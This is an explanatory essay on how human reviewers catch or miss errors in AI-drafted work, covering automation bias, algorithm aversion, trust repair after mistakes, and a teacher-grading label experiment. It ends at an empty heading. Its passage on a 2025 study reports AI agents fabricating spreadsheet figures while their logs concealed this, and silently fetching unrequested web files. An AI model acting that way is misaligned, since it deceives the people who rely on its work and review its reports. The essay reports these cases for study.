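# How people respond to AI errors in shared work: checking, escalation and speed

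## What a reviewer can do when work looks wrong

In human review of AI-drafted work, a person reads what an AI system has produced and decides whether others may rely on it. Offices have long reviewed people's work this way, as when a partner reads an associate's contract or an editor reads a reporter's copy. AI systems now write many first drafts, and some of their mistakes differ from the ones people make. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and management study how well people cope with these mistakes. Their best experiments include a baseline, such as how people treat a colleague's draft or how they perform without AI.

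The following example, used throughout, is invented. On Tuesday a finance manager receives a three-page budget memo that contains 40 figures and is due before the board on Thursday. An AI system or a junior colleague wrote it from the company's accounts. This is a small workflow, a chain of steps in which one party's output becomes the next party's input. The accounts are used to draft the memo, which is then reviewed and sent to the board. The manager is the reviewer, who receives the work and must decide what happens to it. Halfway down page two, the memo lists software licenses at $1.2 million, "up 8 percent on last year". She remembers last year's bill as about $900,000, which would make the rise about a third.

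### The choices and their costs

A reviewer can accept a memo that looks wrong as it stands. This takes no extra work, but if a figure is wrong, the error reaches the board and someone else has to deal with it. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion with invented citations in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. The firm's own review missed the errors and opposing counsel caught them, according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026).

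Or she can check, which means trying to find out for herself whether the work is right. She opens the ledger and looks up last year's licenses. One line might take her five minutes, and all 40 might take much of the afternoon. Checking doesn't fix anything by itself, and she may find that the memo was right and she had misremembered.

If the ledger shows she is right, she can correct the figure herself. This is quick, but the drafter learns nothing from it, and whatever caused the wrong figure may have caused others. If she returns the memo with a note, the drafter has to fix it and she has to wait. A colleague may need until Wednesday but will learn more about licenses. An AI system can deliver a new draft in a minute, but it may also have changed other passages, which she then has to reread.

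Finally, she can escalate by passing her doubt, or the whole decision, to someone else, usually a superior or a second reviewer. Escalation takes that person's time, and the work has to wait in their queue. It catches an error only if that person checks the work. When the chief financial officer assumes that the manager has checked a memo's figures, and the manager assumes that the chief financial officer will, they both approve the memo without checking them.

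In *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Solomon Lijo (2026) compares the time saved by skipping a check with the time errors take up later. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Lijo argues that the second analyst has only borrowed the 28 minutes, because the errors are still in the brief. If they take up more than 28 minutes of anyone's time later, checking would have saved time overall. Two wrong figures put before a board would very probably take up that much.

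The same reasoning gives a rule for when to check. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to untangle if it gets out. Finding it before then saves 590 minutes. If the draft contains an error, the first minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it. That minute therefore saves more time than it takes, on average, only if the chance that the draft contains an error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer should check if the chance is higher than that and sign without checking if it is lower. She should check for longer when drafts are more likely to be wrong, but not in proportion. Lijo's formula gives about 12 minutes when one draft in ten is wrong and about 18 when three in ten are.

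The rule assumes a steady search by someone with no idea where the error is, but a manager who has spotted a suspicious line has a better idea where to look. It also assumes that she knows the error rate, which she can't tell from the draft itself. Lijo calculates that to establish with 95% confidence that a drafter's error rate is under 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

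This arithmetic is the same whoever wrote the memo, but the author still matters because an AI system and a junior colleague may differ in how often they make errors, how hard their errors are to find and how far one error spreads.

### How AI errors can differ from a colleague's

A junior colleague who is unsure of the license figure tends to leave clues, such as a "tbc" in the margin, a suspiciously round number, or a line in the covering email asking the manager to look at page two. AI text reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 medical review, argues that readers are less likely to work out an alternative when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, and so more likely to accept it uncritically. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this as a reasonable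 concern that none of the studies it covers had tested directly.

The manager can also ask the colleague where the $1.2 million came from. The colleague opens a spreadsheet, and the mistake is often visible within a minute. With an AI system, there may be no way to trace the number to its source. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave the same 16 office tasks to human professionals and to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task on a computer by themselves. One task was to extract data from pictures of bills. An agent that could not read the pictures filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers and did not mention this, even in its own working notes. The log was little help, because its steps often just restated the user's instruction (extract the data from these receipts) while the agent was doing something else. In another task, an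 agent failed to read the company reports it was given and fetched other versions from the web without saying so.

These systems date from 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a manager would see today. How they failed matters more for review. People invent figures too, but a colleague who does so knows it and can be held accountable. Here, the log that a careful reviewer would check contained a false account of the work.

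The same fault can also appear in many places, because the AI system may write the memo for all twelve departments, while the junior colleague writes it for only one. Wang and colleagues found that agents did nearly everything by writing small programs, even design work, for which people used a variety of visual tools. They also saw agents misread instructions, for example by grouping entries by date when nobody had asked for that. A program applies a wrong rule to every row it processes. If the license error came from such a rule (say, counting a three-year contract as one year's cost), correcting page two of one memo leaves the other eleven wrong.

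An error that repeats in every memo is easier to find by sampling than scattered slips are, because any memo the reviewer picks will contain it. One change to the rule behind it may also fix all twelve memos, while scattered slips have to be fixed one by one. But the reviewer benefits only if she asks what produced the error instead of just correcting the figure and moving on.

### Relying too much and too little

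Researchers call the aim appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a definition in which a person can tell correct AI advice from incorrect and acts on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. By this standard, a manager who signs everything from a very accurate system gets good results without relying on it appropriately, because she would have signed the bad memo too.

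Automation bias means relying too much on a machine, by accepting its output or missing what it has left out when available evidence shows that it is wrong. The term comes from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s, much of it by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts the best-known early experiment, in which pilots in a simulated engine fire used an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

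The pilots made an error of commission when they followed a wrong instruction. An error of omission happens when a person does nothing because the machine gives no warning. In the budget example, the manager makes an error of commission if she approves the license figure with the contradicting ledger open beside her. She makes an error of omission if the AI attaches a list of "items needing attention" that leaves out an unfunded pension payment, and she checks only what is on the list.

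Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake as automation bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence, so a manager who couldn't see the ledger would not qualify. They would also exclude a manager whose workload left no reasonable time to look. And they separate people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Putting the ledger in front of the manager might help if she never opened it, but would do little if she had read it and still believed the memo.

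The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means avoiding a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when that advice is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, coined the term for forecasters who chose a human's predictions over those of a more accurate statistical method. A manager who found the license error would show algorithm aversion if she sent all future memos to a colleague who is slower and makes more mistakes. If the colleague made fewer mistakes, sending the memos there would be a good choice.

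Measured rates of algorithm aversion and automation bias depend partly on how researchers define them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, coding any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion and any acceptance of incorrect advice as automation bias. Aversion was about 45% in both groups, and bias was 9.0% in one and 3.9% in the other. But this definition of aversion includes people who had a decent reason to doubt the advice, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues were describing a preference for the worse forecaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that automation bias still occurs with AI tools in medical diagnosis and other decisions, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

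### Scoring a review

Suppose the memo contains ten errors. The manager flags eight figures, six of which are wrong. Precision is the share of her flags that are right, 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the errors that she catches, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. She misses four errors, which go to the board, and sends two correct figures back to the drafter.

F1 combines the two measures in one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

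F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is hard to game because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A manager who flagged all 40 figures would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.25. Her F1 would be 0.40, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary average. F1 ignores the size of the errors, so a misspelled department counts as much as a missing million. It also ignores how long she took.

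Time should be measured separately, using throughput and cycle time. Throughput is the amount of finished work a workflow delivers in a given period, such as memos ready for the board per week. Cycle time is how long one memo takes from start to completion, including waiting. A memo that needs half an hour of work but waits two days for the chief financial officer has a cycle time of just over two days. Faster drafting doesn't necessarily improve either measure. If the AI system produces 20 memos a week and the manager can review eight, throughput is eight, and each new memo's cycle time grows with the backlog.

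### Three questions that studies often mix

What people say about AI, whether they catch its errors, and what they do when they doubt its work are separate questions, and the answer to one is a poor guide to the others.

People can rely too heavily on an automated aid even when they underestimate its reliability, as an early experiment showed. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, had 80 students run a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could err and that their gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those on average, against 0.18 for students working without it. Six times the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of those instructions on average. Yet they estimated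 the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, so a questionnaire alone would have suggested that they trusted it too little. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so it produced a net gain despite their heavy over-reliance on its bad advice.

Surveys of office workers have the same limit. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. ("Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to check, repair or redo it.) The 66% is the share who admit to ever having skipped a check. It doesn't measure how often they skip one or how many errors got through as a result.

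Studies are most likely to miss a reviewer's doubt. A manager can feel uneasy about the license figure, fail to find the error, and escalate the memo as doubtful. A recall score counts this as a missed error, although someone later in the workflow may still catch it. She can also find the error and let it through because the meeting is in an hour. Telling these cases apart requires separate records of what reviewers flag and what they escalate. The experiment in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) scored managers' error-catching with F1 and measured their escalations and attitudes separately.

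## How accurate people expect AI and colleagues to be, and how they react to a mistake

Before the manager reads the budget memo, she has a rough estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and that estimate affects how long she looks at it. By Lijo's rule, it should also determine whether she checks the memo at all. Finding the license error changes her estimate, and the size of the change may depend on whether an AI system or a junior colleague wrote the memo.

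### The perfect automation schema

The best-known account of this difference is the perfect automation schema, which the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in the early 2000s. A schema is a set of expectations that people bring to a situation. On this account, people know that they and others make mistakes but expect machines to work almost perfectly, so at first they trust a machine more than a person. The machine's first visible mistake contradicts that expectation, and their trust in it drops sharply, to below their trust in a person who made the same mistake.

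Dzindolet and colleagues ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma had to detect targets in images and could rely on an automated or human aid. The students generally preferred to rely on themselves. They said they favored the automated aid over the human one, but during the task they were more likely to disregard the automated aid.

The researchers used the schema to explain this mismatch. High expectations would account for the good opinions, and disappointment after errors for the low use. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred the schema from the mismatch and did not measure it separately.

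A manager can reasonably lose more trust in an AI system than in a colleague after each makes an error. Suppose she has checked 100 figures from each and found one error by the AI system and ten by the colleague. She then checks ten more from each and finds one error in each batch. The AI system's observed error rate rises from 1% to 1.8% (2 in 110), while the colleague's stays at 10% (11 in 110). The AI system's error was the bigger surprise, so she has good reason to revise her opinion of it more. She still has good reason to prefer its figures, and would be wrong only if she now trusted the colleague more.

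### How many errors people will accept

On the first day that a Copenhagen hospital used an algorithm to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, the algorithm misclassified the first patient. The team was surprised by how skeptical this made them, and wondered how many errors would have been acceptable. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a poll taken at a morning conference of the radiology department. It asked radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators what error rate they would accept from human readers and from AI models in diagnosing knee osteoarthritis. On average, 44 respondents accepted an error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI.

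In an earlier validation, the same algorithm had an error rate of 13%. Human readers had error rates of 10–14% on a similar task, measured against experts. The staff's limit for people therefore roughly matched human error rates, but their limit for AI was about half the algorithm's rate. Under those limits, the hospital would have to reject an algorithm that did about as well as its own staff.

The poll was informal, and everyone answered the question about people first, which may have led them to give a lower number for AI. The team also left out a 45th respondent, who would have accepted a 30% error rate from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would make the averages about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, and shrink the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3.

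Doctors in larger surveys also set high standards for AI. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which covered ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology, 64.1% of respondents said that an AI system for disease screening would have to outperform the average specialist. The share was higher, at 80.1%, for AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis, even though the specialist could still catch the AI's errors. Perhaps the respondents saw little point in consulting an aid that was no better than they were.

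People may set a strict limit on AI errors because they expect high accuracy, as the schema holds, or because they distrust AI. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that their staff lacked confidence in AI. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* provides a clearer example of distrust. In its survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI system's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. Yet only 8.2% rated the current accuracy of AI tools for diagnosing skin cancer as good, while 44.2% rated it as poor or fair. As a group, they demanded far more of AI than they expected from it. The error rate people will accept is therefore weak evidence for the schema, which is a claim about what they expect.

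Interviews are more informative here because people give their reasons. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study from Sweden, found that participants were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI system. They felt that it was human to err, but most expected healthcare technology to make no mistakes. This expectation closely matches the schema Dzindolet and colleagues described.

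Two of the women gave a different reason. They pointed out that an AI system's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm. That is a sensible reason to set a stricter limit for AI, even without expecting it to be perfect. The same concern applies to the twelve budget memos.

The double standard may also matter less when people have to weigh it against other things. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* used conjoint analysis, in which people rank packages of features and researchers calculate how much each feature affected the rankings. Several patients commented that AI should not be used at all, but whether a human or an AI system made the decision had little effect on the rankings. The error rate and having a second reader check the result mattered much more. The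 patients hardly minded whether that second reader was human or AI.

Standards also depend on the setting. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports an online survey from September 2024 in which 170 people answered questions about both settings. Of these people, 24.1% rated accuracy "extremely important" in AI tools for work, and 8.8% did so for AI tools in private life. The survey had no matching question about human colleagues, so it can't show whether people hold AI to a higher standard than they hold colleagues.

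### Choosing the worse forecaster

Dietvorst and colleagues, who coined the term "algorithm aversion", tested what people do after they see a machine err. In five studies, participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the human's future forecasts would determine their pay. Participants who had watched the model had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

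The last result is the most important because these participants had seen both sets of forecasts, so they had evidence that the human was less accurate. Someone who had seen only the model's errors might reasonably hope that the human made fewer. These participants sharply revised their opinion of the model, and many ended up with the worse forecaster as a result. The models in these studies produced single numbers, however, so the results don't show how people would treat a system that writes a whole memo.

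Four years later, Logg and colleagues found nearly the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. As Besanson and Todeschini summarize it, people often gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person, especially on objective tasks. The two findings are compatible if people's reactions depend on whether they have seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the advice go wrong, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen the model's mistakes. The schema would predict both results, with appreciation giving way to aversion after the first error.

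### After an error and an apology

Two experiments in the 2026 paper *Apologizing artificial intelligence* compared the effect of apologizing for an error and explaining it when the adviser was an AI and when it was a human expert. Participants either estimated weights, which have a right answer, or scored attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. They received accurate advice, then one large error, and then either an apology or none. The figures here come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consulting firm OwnYourAI.

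The researchers tracked reliance with a standard measure, the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between a person's own estimate and the advice that the person moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate toward an adviser's. Someone who guesses 70 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 78 has a weight of advice of 0.8. When the adviser erred and apologized, this measure fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. The person in the example would now settle on 73.5 kilograms if the advice came from the AI and 74.6 if it came from the expert. The fall for the human expert was about three-quarters as large as the fall for the AI, so most of the AI's fall was a reaction to a large error, regardless of who made it.

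Stated confidence did not fall significantly further for the AI than for the expert. This is surprising, because people who had more confidence in an adviser also relied on it more. A questionnaire about confidence would still not have detected the larger drop in reliance on the AI.

Reliance on the AI fell more steeply for weights than for attractiveness. This fits the schema well, since people presumably expect a machine to be good at estimating weights but not at judging beauty. A simple apology from the AI did not restore reliance in either task. For weights, an apology that gave a reason helped, and blaming the input data worked better than admitting a limitation of the tool. Blaming the data also restored more reliance on the AI than on the human expert. OwnYourAI attributes this to people assuming that an AI system's competence is fixed. They would expect a flaw in the tool to cause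 the same error again, whereas bad data might be a one-off.

Restoring a reviewer's reliance on an AI system after a mistake is useful only if the reason given for the mistake is true. Suppose the system attributes the error in the license figure to the accounts when it actually misread a three-year contract. The manager would then trust the next eleven memos more than she should and look for the fault in the wrong place.

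Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, found no difference between a human and a machine partner. In the study, 44 students played scouts in a simulated military mission, following either a human soldier or a four-legged robot that could detect explosives. An experimenter controlled both characters, though the students with the robot believed it acted on its own. Partway through, an explosive went off a few meters ahead. The partner then explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the fastest route because time was short.

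On a five-point scale, ratings of the partner's ability fell from about 4 to about 2.4 after the explosion, whether the partner was a soldier or a robot. The partner's explanation affected ratings more clearly than the type of partner did. Ratings of benevolence, meaning how much the partner seemed to have the student's interests at heart, recovered to 3.8 after the sensor explanation but fell to 2.7 after the speed explanation. These averages were the same for the soldier and the robot.

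With 22 students per partner, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between human and robot. The students also saw the two partners as only slightly different, rating the soldier's human-likeness at 2.71 out of 5 and the robot's at 2.20. Kox and colleagues measured only opinions. They had told the students to stay close to their partner at all times, so nobody could show distrust by taking another route. The result therefore doesn't contradict the apology experiments, in which stated confidence also fell about equally for human and AI and only reliance differed.

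TU Dortmund describes another experiment, with 261 participants, in which a conversational AI agent failed and then tried to repair the damage, either in a human-like way or by explaining its error. Both approaches restored stated trust about equally, but more people kept using the agent after an explanation. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, measured behavior directly by having education experts revise deliberately wrong scores for student work, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI.

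Trust is harder to repair as errors accumulate. In a study of robot co-workers, apologies, denials, explanations and promises to do better all failed to fully restore trust after three mistakes, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023). This reaction is reasonable, because three mistakes are a better guide than a promise to how the robot will do on the next task.

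If people forgive colleagues because they are human, a more human-like machine might earn more forgiveness. Kox and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trust fell more steeply for machine-like agents. But *New brain study*, in DT Next, describes an experiment in which human-like behavior did not prevent a loss of trust. Fifty young men made joint decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot that either gestured and made eye contact or stood still. Errors such as interrupting or pushing illogical ideas damaged trust in both versions. With the animated robot, errors also raised participants' levels of oxytocin, a hormone that researchers associate with bonding, and higher levels were associated with lower trust and fewer accepted suggestions. The researchers think the robot's lively behavior made a technical fault feel like bad manners. The sample was small and all male, but the result suggests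 that a chatty manner may not protect trust in an AI system when it makes a mistake.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

If a junior colleague gets a difficult lease calculation right, the manager can usually assume that he can add up a column. AI systems are less predictable because they can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. An addition error in the memo might therefore alarm her more than a mistake in the lease calculation would.

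Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 adults in the United States. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on their group, they saw it fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Then they bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it got right. For each task, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because the bid didn't affect the price, it made sense for participants to bid what the chance was worth to them.

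More failures led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of two or three cents, which would be as large as that of two extra failures.

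Earlier studies found that people rate a system as less accurate when it fails on easy tasks. Anthis and colleagues found some evidence of this in their own data. Participants' general expectations of how well AI would perform for them worsened more after easy failures, although their bids did not differ significantly. People seem to judge AI more harshly for easy mistakes when asked for their opinion, but they may not act on that judgment when their own money is at stake.

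A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per attempt to someone who doesn't mind risk, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. Participants bid only 27 cents after seeing a single failure, which may reflect caution or doubt about the instructions they had to write themselves. If such doubts lowered every bid in proportion, participants would have bid 15 cents after five failures, but the average was 21. People therefore reacted less strongly to additional failures than the success rates alone would justify. Some of that is sensible, because ten diagrams are a small sample and people already have views about AI. Everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show how much the first one lowered bids.

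People may also hold one AI system's mistake against others. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in different settings, in which participants generalized more broadly from an AI error than from a comparable human one. This seems to happen because people believe AI is inflexible and doesn't learn from its mistakes, which is sometimes true. Lenskjold and colleagues note that approved medical AI devices usually can't adapt, so they give the same answer for the same X-ray on day 1 and day 100.

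How far the manager should generalize from one error depends on what the memos have in common. If one AI system wrote all twelve, an error in one is a good reason to check the other eleven, but a much weaker reason to distrust a different company's system that schedules her meetings. If a colleague had made the error, she would probably not suspect everyone else in the office.

### Testing the schema

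The schema accounts for the Swedish women's wish for faultless technology, the move away from a better forecaster after seeing it err, and the extra loss of reliance when an AI adviser gets a weight wrong. But it makes two separate predictions, that people will trust a machine more than a person at first and that they will forgive it less after a mistake.

In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) tested how accurate people expect AI to be and how they react when it makes a mistake. About 820 people each took part in one of three experiments, deciding on loans, assessing simulated X-rays or judging containers in a chemical plant. Each participant received recommendations, supposedly from an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert, and then made the final decision. Half saw one obviously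 wrong recommendation, and the rest saw only correct ones.

Neither prediction did well. Participants trusted the human expert most in all three experiments, as the average ratings out of 100 show:

| Task | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

A wrong recommendation made people less willing to follow the adviser, but in the loan and X-ray experiments they were no more forgiving of the human than of the machines. They also didn't expect either to be nearly perfect. In the X-ray task, they estimated the advisers' reliability at 77% on average, when it was actually 90% or 100%. The students in Skitka's study similarly underestimated the reliability of their flight aid.

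The participants in Rieger and colleagues' loan experiment said they were more willing to be assessed by an AI than by a human, so this was not a general dislike of machines. They may have thought a machine would be less biased. They also said they trusted the human expert more, but they followed all three advisers' recommendations about equally closely. The apology experiments showed the reverse, with differences in behavior but not in stated confidence.

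The conflict with earlier work may arise partly because, as Rieger and colleagues point out, the people in many older comparisons were not experts. In a later online experiment, again with simulated X-rays, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues compared an AI with both an expert and a novice (*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*). Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. So whether people initially trust AI more depends on whom it is compared with. The manager might trust an AI memo more than a new trainee's and less than one from the chief financial officer. Forgiveness after a failure did not differ among the three.

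The schema may also combine two separate beliefs. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that separately measures high expectations (the belief that automation performs very well) and all-or-none beliefs (that it either works perfectly or doesn't work at all). The two were only weakly related, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how much trust people lost after an error.

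This weakens the original account's central claim, that people react so badly to an error because they had high expectations. A manager who expects 99 of every 100 figures to be correct can find the license error, fix it and keep using the system, because she never thought it was perfect. Another manager who expects less accuracy, but thinks software either works or is broken, may stop using the system after the same error.

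## Whether people correct the same mistake from AI and from a colleague

How much a manager trusts an AI system may not predict whether they correct its figures. Ordinary work is a poor place to compare how managers treat errors from AI and from colleagues, because the two make different errors. If managers corrected more of a colleague's errors, those errors might just have been easier to spot.

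### Changing only the label

A labeling experiment avoids this problem. Researchers show every reviewer the same flawed work, but tell a random half that an AI system produced it and the other half that a person did. With the budget memo, 200 managers would read the same three pages with the same wrong license figure. Because the split is random, the two groups should be about equally skilled and patient. If 60 of 100 managers correct the figure when told a colleague wrote the memo, and only 45 of 100 do when told an AI wrote it, the label is the likely reason for the difference.

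The design deliberately leaves out other differences between AI and human work, such as missing clues and untraceable figures. It measures how people respond to the name on the work, not how many errors survive in real AI drafts. The result also depends on the other label, since an AI system might do well against a trainee and badly against a senior expert.

### A wrong mark on a student's exercise

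Goulas and colleagues used this design with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with each of its five answers marked correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a score of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. The score was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw one with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise should get.

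The outcome was the distance between that mark and the correct one, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − correct mark|

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

When a score that was too harsh was labeled as a colleague's, the final score was off by an average of 1.38 points. Labeling it as an AI's increased that error by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%. If every remaining error was on the low side, a student who deserved an 8 ended up with about 6.6 under the colleague label and about 6.3 under the AI label, a difference equivalent to three points on a 100-point scale.

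An average like this can arise in different ways. Every teacher might have been slightly less generous after seeing the AI label. Or, if teachers either fixed the score fully or left it alone, about 46 in 100 would have left the colleague's 5 unchanged and about 56 in 100 would have left the AI's. The gap measures how far the final marks were off, not how many teachers changed the score, although Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from the university where one of the researchers works, describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction.

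The 22% is also the largest of several possible figures. The unadjusted averages were 1.38 and 1.58, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. The difference rises to 0.26 after adjusting for the teacher's subject and county, and to 0.30 after also adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and how generously the teacher had marked an earlier exercise. The 95% confidence interval for the last estimate runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

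For scores that were too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 under the colleague's label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. But the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, so the label could still have had an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. When Goulas and colleagues analyzed both cases together, however, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores.

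The label mattered less than the preset score. Even when the score was attributed to a colleague and the answers were already marked, teachers left on average almost half of a three-point error in place if it was harsh and nearly two-thirds if it was lenient. Some of this may be kindness or habit, since a teacher may feel that a student who tried deserves more than a 2. But reviewers who start from someone else's score seem to stay close to it, whoever supplied it.

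### Why a harsh AI score might survive

After entering a mark, the teachers rated the original grader on ability, good intent, fairness and responsibility, and on whether they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis to estimate how much of any effect of the label on teachers' corrections to the score came through their opinion of the grader.

For harsh scores, the researchers attribute 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%, to perceived ability and 0.143 points, or 47%, to perceived responsibility. The shares total more than 100% because the researchers estimated each separately and the two overlap. The researchers think teachers let the AI's strict score stand because they saw it as a competent and accountable grader. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash Business School that "when it's being strict, people read that as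 competence."

This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' views of AI. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged 0.03 for belief that AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 for how ethical that would be. Nearly half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, so they objected to AI grading rather than to AI in general. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou's summary: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

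People could dislike AI grading in general and still respect one strict AI grader, but the ratings of that grader don't clearly show respect. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's for both harsh and lenient scores, though the difference was smaller for harsh ones. If, for example, the AI label lowered the ability rating by one point, and each extra point of ability added 0.1 to the gap, then perceived ability would make the AI's gap 0.1 smaller. The researchers find this pattern for lenient scores but the opposite for harsh ones, which they take to mean that the AI label raised perceived ability.

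Both statements can be true only if adjusting for the teachers' characteristics reverses the difference in ratings. Otherwise, teachers who thought less of the grader's ability must have left more of its error in place, which would be the reverse of the proposed explanation. The timing of the ratings adds to the doubt, because teachers gave them after marking and may have rated the grader kindly to justify leaving a harsh score alone. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive.

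The teachers may instead have been reacting to the colleague. They rated the human grader better when the score was lenient than when it was harsh, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Perhaps they saw a harsh colleague as unfair and stepped in on the student's behalf, but saw a harsh AI as applying a rule. The experiment had no group that saw the score without a named source, so it can't separate extra deference to the AI from extra suspicion of a strict colleague. Either way, the mismatch between opinion and behavior is the opposite of the one Dzindolet and colleagues found in Oklahoma, where students spoke well of the automated aid and then disregarded it.

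### Who deferred most

The AI label had its clearest effect on harsh scores among teachers who might seem best prepared to question it. It added 0.46 points to the gap among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, and 0.49 among those who rated their own technological literacy highly. The effect was small and could have been due to chance among teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree or were less confident with technology. By subject, the effect was largest among humanities teachers, at 0.53 points, and close to zero among mathematics and science teachers.

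The data don't fully support Monash Business School's presentation of this as a warning about the people who promote AI in schools. The effect was significant among younger teachers and not among older ones, but that doesn't prove that the two groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age. The measure of technological literacy is also rough, because teachers rated themselves. The median was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so most teachers considered themselves good with technology. The safer conclusion is that youth, education and confidence with computers gave no visible protection.

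### What the marking task leaves out

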